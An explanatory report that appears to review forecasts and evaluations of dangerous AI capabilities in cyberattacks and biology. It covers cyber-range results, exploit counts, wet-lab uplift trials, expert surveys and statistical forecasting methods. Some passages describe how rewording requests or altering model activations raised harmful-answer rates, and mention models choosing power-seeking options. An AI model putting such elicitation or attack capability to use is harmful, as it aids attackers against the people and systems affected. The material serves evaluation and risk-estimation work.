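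The test was somewhat easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake in the network's router that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and no human defenders were watching. Nobody knows how the models would have done on the range AISI had planned, so although the forecast failed, the test was not a clean check of it. However, AISI thinks larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could have improved the models' results, so the test may also have understated their abilities in some ways.

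GPT-6 Astra had been available since early September. If AISI tested much the same version, a model able to solve the range existed for about three months before the public learned that it could. A better forecast would have had to predict this ability before any test existed that could show it.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tasks on which Sol, the older model, had partial success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios, rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra had higher success rates at every difficulty level except the hardest, where neither model solved any tasks. The table lists these results with the earlier ones.

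| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | Opus 4.6: 16 | Mythos Preview: 22 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | Opus 4.6: none | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Working attacks on Firefox | Opus 4.6: 2 | Mythos Preview: 181 |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% | GPT-6 Astra: 30% |
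| FrontierCyber, hard | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: none | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed |

In the Irregular results, GPT-5.6 Sol already completed about a quarter of attack scenarios, and the next model completed more than half. That is a large improvement for one generation, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores already showed some of the ability. It seems to appear suddenly only if Zero Energy is considered alone. Every score on FrontierCyber's hardest level is now zero, as scores on Zero Energy once were, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

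The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as finding "currently no evidence" that the acceleration since April will slow down. This finding is limited because AISI has no single scale that covers the whole period. Its time-horizon tasks had become too easy by May, and it has published results for only three models on Zero Energy. The results make it less likely that Mythos Preview was an isolated jump, but they don't establish a new doubling time.

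They also do not show when harm will occur. The same article mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It does not report which models the attackers used or what they could have done without AI, so these attacks cannot be placed on any of the curves. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the design of Zero Energy, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

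### The virology test

In biology, experts have made two forecasts that can be checked, and both were wrong, in opposite directions. For the first, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. One question was when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to diagnose and fix problems in laboratory experiments.

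Most survey participants expected AI to reach this level on the virology test after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so most participants' forecasts were at least five years too late. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own areas of expertise, while o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

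This was a failure of expert judgement, so it is not direct evidence against extrapolation. The study did not publish a forecast from a curve fitted to earlier models' scores, so it does not show whether extrapolation would have done better than the experts.

The median expert also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising fivefold to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which the experts had expected in the 2030s. The study's full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers adopted safeguards and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen orders.

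### The laboratory trial

A troubleshooting test measures how well a model answers questions, but making a weapon also requires someone to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work in a laboratory with or without AI help. The 76 people without AI could use the internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. These models included o3, which had matched the virologists a few months earlier.

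The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing particles of a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made novices worse, and it doesn't show that AI had no effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.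 By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

People with AI did get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated effect is modest, and the interval includes no effect.

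This resembles Opus 4.6's result of 16 steps out of 32, a partial success that came shortly before complete success. There is less reason to expect the same in biology, because a person still has to carry out the laboratory steps, whereas a more capable model can carry out more of a cyberattack itself. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because video shows manual technique better than text does. But better models could remove some of the obstacles. For example, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, which held people back in the DNA-assembly task.

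Several factors may explain the gap between o3's test score and the laboratory result. Experts wrote the virology test's questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But more practice might not have closed the gap, since people who used AI more did no better in the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to check. Epoch AI argued in an earlier review of such tests that benchmarks nearly always miss some complexities of real work, which makes high scores hard to interpret as risk.

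Other evidence suggests a larger effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. This finding and the trial's result can both be true, because writing a plan is only the first stage and the trial measured whether people could finish the work. Together they suggest that AI's effect depends heavily on which stage evaluators measure.

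### Forecasts of the trial's result

While the trial was under way, its organisers asked FRI to collect forecasts of its results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The figures are each group's median forecast of the share of novices who would complete the core sequence.

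| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about laboratory work made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so their ranking could change in another survey. But respondents as a whole expected AI to more than double the success rate, and even the superforecasters expected it to double.

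In the two surveys, experts expected models to reach the virology test result much later than they did. They also expected the practical benefit to beginners to come much too early, or at least to be much too large. A forecaster therefore can't correct for these errors by moving all the experts' dates earlier.

The surveys also suggest that people may not believe their own conditional forecasts. In the first study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. By the time of the second survey, o3 had done so, but the median estimate of the risk in 2028 was still 0.3%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because different people answered the two surveys and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the second group either had not heard of o3's result or did not think it raised the risk nearly as much as the first group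 had predicted.

After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to estimate the risk if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would thus roughly double the original 0.3% estimate, which shows that respondents thought an outbreak also depends on many other things.

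### How much a few cases can show

The cyber results and the virology test are only weak evidence that forecasts of dangerous capabilities tend to be too slow. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time were too slow, as were its forecast about Zero Energy and the experts' forecast about virologists. But if forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, four independent errors would all fall on the same side one time in eight. These four are not independent, since three come from AISI and concern a few closely related models.

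The cases may also be unrepresentative. A forecast that is off by five years attracts more attention than one that proves roughly right, such as OpenAI's expectation in December 2025 that its models would soon reach High in cybersecurity. Without a list of forecasts recorded in advance, including unremarkable ones, nobody can calculate how often such forecasts fail or by how much.

A few cases can still refute a general rule. AISI's experience shows that a trend fitted carefully to a particular danger may not hold for even the next two models. The laboratory trial shows that a model can match the best virologists on a test without producing a large, reliable gain for novices. These results do not show that trends are useless or that AI will not help novices later. None of the cases here compares a curve with expert judgement on the same question.

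Early warnings were also more clearly useful in cyber than in biology. A developer that increased its testing when AISI's estimated doubling time fell, or when Opus 4.6 got halfway through the cyber range, would have acted in time for Mythos Preview. In biology, someone who treated the virology test as an alarm would have acted in April 2025, but that summer's trial found no clear effect. The test may have been a false alarm or an early one.

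Repeating the trial with newer models would help to decide this, but only if the trial were much larger. Respondents to the second survey expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that would be about five people in 2026 and eight or nine in 2030, compared with the four who succeeded in 2025.

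## Methods that look for a capability before it appears in scores

Claude Opus 4.6 got through half of AISI's simulated network attack before any model could finish it. Evaluators can deliberately look for early signs like this, sometimes even on tasks that every model fails. They can predict a score from a model's results on other tests, fine-tune smaller models on the task, measure failures in more detail, or extrapolate from the riskiest responses in a small test.

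### Predicting a score from other scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this pattern to predict results on harder tests. They began with the scores of 77 models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second mostly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

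To predict a model's score s on a new task, they fitted the formula

log(s / (1 − s)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the three factors, and α and the βs are constants. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve, as in METR's fit. Within a family, the factors rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation, but some families got more ability than others from the same computation. The factors already reflect that difference, so a forecaster can fit one curve to models from many developers.

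Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the amount used to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and tested them on 30 models trained with more. The tasks included some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. For arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that amount because too many of the smaller models could already do them. They could often predict where scores would rise sharply using only models that did slightly better than chance. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. The predictions held up, even for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

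They then tested the method on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many rounds. They left out the top tenth of models and predicted GPT-4's results accurately from models that scored at least ten points lower. Only a handful of models were left out, so this is weaker evidence than the check on 20 new models.

The formula uses the new model's scores on the standard tests, so it could have predicted GPT-4's results as an agent only after GPT-4 had been run on those tests. Such a prediction is useful if the agent test is expensive or dangerous to run, but it doesn't show when a capability will arrive. Forecasters also can't fit the formula's constants unless some models already score above chance on the target task.

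In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted when models would reach given benchmark scores by first forecasting their general ability. They measured this ability by Elo rating, which rises when people prefer a model's answers to those of its rivals. They fitted a straight line to the best ratings over time, then an S-shaped curve relating rating to benchmark score. In an invented example, the best rating is 1,350 today and rises by 10 points a month, and models rated 1,350, 1,400 and 1,450 score 27%, 50% and 73% on a benchmark. The forecast is then 50% in five months and 73% in ten. If the best rating in five months is 25 points lower than expected, the score will be 38% instead of 50%.

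Before forecasting, they tested six versions of the method on past results from 38 models. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding the Elo step reduced it to 9.5, and using Ruan and colleagues' first factor instead reduced it to 8.2. They still chose Elo because almost every leading model had a public rating. Some of these tests covered forecasts only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for the following year.

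Their forecasts for January 2026 can now be compared with what happened. Weak elicitation uses simple tools and prompts, and strong elicitation uses the best publicly reported set-up. The table also includes the median forecasts from a survey about progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* discuss this survey.

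| Benchmark | Curve, weak elicitation | Curve, strong elicitation | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54% | 87% | 88% | about 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |

The strong-elicitation forecast was about six points too high for software repair and 16 points too low for cybersecurity. The survey's errors were in the same directions and slightly larger. This is one of the few cases in which forecasts from people and from a fitted curve can be compared on nearly the same question. The two were about equally accurate, though two benchmarks are too few to show which is better.

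Too little effort at elicitation may explain the error on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues found that strong and weak elicitation gave similar results on it, and suspected that few people had yet tried hard to raise the scores. If so, their "strong" curve started too low. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from models made before developers began training models to reason at length.

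Their predicted date for Cybench was further off. They expected the best score to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. AI World reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every challenge on the first attempt. Opus 4.6 had come close to 100% in February, although accounts differ on whether it needed repeated attempts. The score passed 90% at or before the early end of the interval. Anthropic runs only 35 of the challenges and no longer considers the benchmark useful for tracking progress, so forecasters can't use it to follow later models.

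Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026. Their interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that almost no outcome would count against the forecast.

General ability predicts scores worst at the two ends of the S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies Epoch's index, found that general ability accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But they think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. A forecaster using those estimates would expect success too late. At the top of the curve, scores are too close together to be informative. Epoch AI notes that many of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which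 obscured how much better Mythos Preview was at developing attacks.

Predictions can also be wrong when developers concentrate on different skills. Several Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted, but lower on a test that involves images. If a developer trained a model heavily for cyberattacks, a prediction based on its general ability would likewise understate the danger.

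### Fine-tuning smaller models

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still show the ability. They used this shift to predict when larger models would manage the task without fine-tuning, with only a few examples in the prompt.

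They describe the point at which an ability appears with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, and B is the score of a model that cannot do the task. The score stays at B until the loss falls to E, the turning point, and then rises at a rate set by A. Snell and colleagues took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from different stages of its training and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. They then fitted a formula for how the turning point depends on the number of examples D:

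E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

When D is reduced to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, the formula gives the turning point for models without fine-tuning.

In an invented example with α equal to 1, the turning point is at a loss of 2.3 with 4,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 250. It falls by 0.1 each time the data is cut to a quarter, so three more such cuts would bring the data to about four examples and the turning point to 1.8. A developer who knows the scaling law for the model's loss can then calculate the computing power needed to reach a loss of 1.8.

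Snell and colleagues checked their predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the more fully trained copies to see how early they could have made a successful prediction. The last column of the table converts this lead into time, assuming developers quadruple the computing power of their largest runs every year.

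| Task | Computation needed for the ability, relative to the best model used for the prediction | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, broad exam questions | 4.3 times | about 13 months |
| GSM8K, math word problems | 3.9 times | about 12 months |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | about 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA, common-sense questions | 1.9 times | about 6 months |

Six to 13 months of warning would often be enough. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores reached much further ahead, but only for problems that small models sometimes solved. The leads in the table are also the best cases. On the math problems, one prediction failed even though another with less computation had succeeded.

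Snell and colleagues also applied their method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but no Llama 2 model that large exists to test the prediction. They expected the ability to appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion model. An error of 0.1, which they counted as a success on the other tasks, would be two thirds of that difference.

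The method requires access to the model's weights at several stages and a supply of examples for fine-tuning. Examples of software repair are easy to find, but examples for biological weapons would be instructions for making them, which a developer has good reason not to collect. A harmless substitute task avoids this problem, but the forecast then depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real task. Models trained on different text also need their own experiments. Snell and colleagues had to repeat the fine-tuning for a second version of their models, but they then correctly predicted that this version would gain the ability at a higher loss than the first.

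Fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Snell and colleagues also don't know why it shifts the turning point. It might speed up learning that more pre-training would have produced anyway, or it might bring out an ability the small model already has. If anyone can download and fine-tune the small model, which explanation is right hardly matters for safety, because any dangerous ability the fine-tuned model has is already available to them.

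### Measuring failures more finely

Evaluators can learn more from a failed attempt by recording how far the model got. AISI did this with its 32-step attack by counting the steps completed. Evaluators can also run a task many more times, since a model that seems unable to do it may succeed once in a few hundred tries.

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who sees only failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that makes this probability less than 5%. After 100 failures, the highest success rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. For larger tests, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

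| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If a model succeeds at a task 3% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So even if a model fails all 100 attempts in an evaluation, an attacker who makes another 100 could still be almost certain to succeed at least once.

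More attempts can also give earlier warning. Suppose three successive models have success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 9%. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts with each model has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one success from the first and a 63% chance from the second. With 3,000 attempts, the chance for the first model rises to 95%. At the price Anthropic paid per attempt in its Firefox experiment, 3,000 attempts would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is little for a developer of frontier models. Testing on this scale is not feasible if each attempt needs a laboratory.

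Spreading a hundred attempts over many tasks gives a better estimate of the share of tasks a model can do at all than making all hundred at one task. Repeated runs of the same task in METR's data usually all succeed or all fail, so an evaluator who picks one task may learn a great deal about it and almost nothing about similar tasks.

Evaluators can also measure how much help a model needs, which can distinguish between models with the same pass rate. Suppose two models each complete a ten-stage task about 0.6% of the time. The first succeeds 95% of the time on each of nine stages but only 1% of the time on the remaining one. The second succeeds 60% of the time on every stage. If evaluators supply the answer to the hardest stage, the first model's success rate rises to 63%, while supplying the answer to any one stage raises the second model's rate only to 1%. The first model needs just one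 more skill to be dangerous, and a person who has that skill could misuse the model now.

Measuring very low rates by repeated sampling soon takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests. The most likely answer from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the same model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

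Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate a model's rate of harmful answers from fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sampled from that version. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0001, the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force for the same accuracy. It could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually include no harmful answers.

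The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harm. If the AI system that judges the answers wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a true rate of one in 10,000 will look like two in 10,000. The method is also hard to apply to abilities. Angell and colleagues could make a version of the model that refuses less, but nobody can easily alter a model to complete a cyberattack it does not know how to carry out.

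### From a small test to billions of queries

Even a careful test of a few thousand queries can miss behaviour that appears when millions of people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how bad the worst case would be among many more queries than they had tested. They started from the premise that every query has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if it does not do so in the test. They measured this probability for each query in a small test and looked at how the highest values grew as they added queries.

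Extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests a pattern for these values. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share with a score above ψ should fall along a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set the left-hand side to log(1/n), which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. They then convert this score back to a probability.

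An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose that one test query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If ψ follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Expected chance of the behaviour for the riskiest query |
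|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

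These experiments mostly measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and checked them for key information. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also forecast, with fairly small errors, how often different instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions.

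The longest forecasts covered up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but they didn't test this. They also assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries, whereas people who want to misuse a model may change their questions when the first ones fail.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that such forecasts can fail even when the queries come from the same source. The forecasts are reliable only if the straight line continues beyond the test and the test contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If one query in 50,000 belongs to an especially risky kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none, whereas a million later queries will include about 20. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on real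 users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, to forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

A model can also be trained to make the forecast more accurate. The training method repeatedly divides the queries into a small test set and a larger set, forecasts the worst case in the larger set, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It allows only adjustments that would lower a query's risk, to keep the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with hidden dangers. It is unclear how well the method would work for dangerous capabilities in a frontier model.

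Another method, used in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) on models whose internal workings are hidden, approaches rare events in stages. Each stage raises the threshold so that about a tenth of cases pass, and five stages reach events with a probability of about one in 100,000. The experiments cover responses that are far too long or repetitive, which are easier to score than dangerous advice.

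A forecast of this kind is relevant to the gap between the ability date and the use date. If a developer moves a model from a thousand testers to a million users, the forecast can suggest whether a behaviour that nobody saw in testing is likely to appear soon after release. It doesn't predict what a larger model will be able to do, because all the queries go to the same model.

### Signs inside the model

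An ability may begin to form inside a model before its answers improve. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The model soon memorised its training examples but failed on new ones for a long time, then quite suddenly began to get them right. After working out how the finished model did the addition, the researchers found that this mechanism had developed steadily before accuracy on new examples jumped.

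The researchers could track the mechanism only because they had first studied the finished model. Nobody knows what to look for when no model has the ability yet. Snell and colleagues mention this kind of research as a possible complement to fine-tuning, but the best-known demonstrations use small models and narrow tasks. No one seems to have published a case yet in which an internal sign predicted when a frontier model would gain a dangerous ability.

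### What evaluators have to know already

These methods work only if someone has already named the ability and found a way to recognise it. Snell and colleagues' method needs examples of the task, and Jones and colleagues' method needs a definition of the behaviour, so neither can be used for an ability that nobody has thought of. Building a test also takes time, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

The results also depend on how well evaluators elicit a model's abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up used by Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2% with the best public set-up. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation, but not until January 2028 with weak elicitation.

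Making more attempts does not correct for poor elicitation. Angell and colleagues asked another AI system to reword their harmful requests without trying to trick the models. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a new wording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who made 10,000 attempts using only the original wording would still have had a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

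## Threat models, uplift trials and safety margins

Even a perfect forecast of a model's test scores would not show when the model becomes dangerous. The critics' third premise rests on the claim that nobody knows where along a curve a given danger begins. Researchers have tried to find that point by estimating how AI changes each stage of an attack and by measuring how much it helps people in controlled trials. Neither approach has located it precisely, so developers also need a way to act before they know when the danger will arrive.

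### Dividing a harm into stages

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. Engineers have long used similar methods for nuclear plants. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a research workshop, is one of several recent attempts to adapt them to AI. For cyberattacks, the expected damage in a year is

N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each one makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. P is itself a product. It multiplies the chance of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

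The table gives an invented example.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of taking control, once inside | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of doing damage, once in control | 25% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $43 million |

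The damage more than quadruples, although no single estimate rises by more than 60%. Errors also multiply, so if all six estimates for the world with AI are 20% too high, the total is about three times the correct figure.

### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to fill in such a table with real estimates. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one stage, in which a criminal group creates malicious software and installs it at a large company. The researchers chose five exercises from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 and 330 minutes to solve. For each exercise, they asked security experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest exercise its AI model could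 solve.

The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They put it at 30% to 35% with the leading models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve everything in Cybench. These estimates link a scale based on human working time to an attacker's chance of success, which the curves don't do. But only seven experts answered every question, the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what was asked, and the group spent about 15 minutes on each exercise. The ranges are also too wide to locate a threshold. If a developer decided that a 50% chance was too dangerous, a model that solved all of Cybench could be above or below that limit.

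In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. They took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the figures for attacks without AI mainly from past incidents. They then linked each figure to a model's results on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

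Nine experts estimated how AI would change the figures for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which the attacker locks the company's data until it pays. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence for ten figures at five levels of AI ability. The experts discussed their answers and revised them. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each figure from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of annual damage that reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

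This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the project. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its estimates of the chance of completing a stage were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

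The best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage seemed to fall in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute this apparent fall partly to the simulated experts, who often gave a range narrower than the original and so left out rare but very costly attacks. Expected damage was considerably higher still for a hypothetical model that solved both benchmarks.

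Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents. Claude Mythos Preview also reached the top of Cybench's scale about six months after the researchers ran their simulations, so the experts would have to start again with a harder test.

### When the figures depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage gives the right answer only if each estimate assumes the attacker has completed the earlier stages. Suppose an attack has five stages. Half of all companies are poorly defended, and attackers complete each stage there 80% of the time. At the other half, which are well defended, they complete each stage 20% of the time. The average for each stage is 50%, so an expert who treats the stages as independent would put the chance of a complete attack at 3%. The true chance is 16%, because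 an attacker who gets through the first stage is probably in a poorly defended company, where the later stages are easier too.

SaferAI asks experts to assume that the previous stage has succeeded, which reduces this error if they can do so consistently, but that is difficult. One expert gave a figure one third of the starting value, which they had apparently ignored, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

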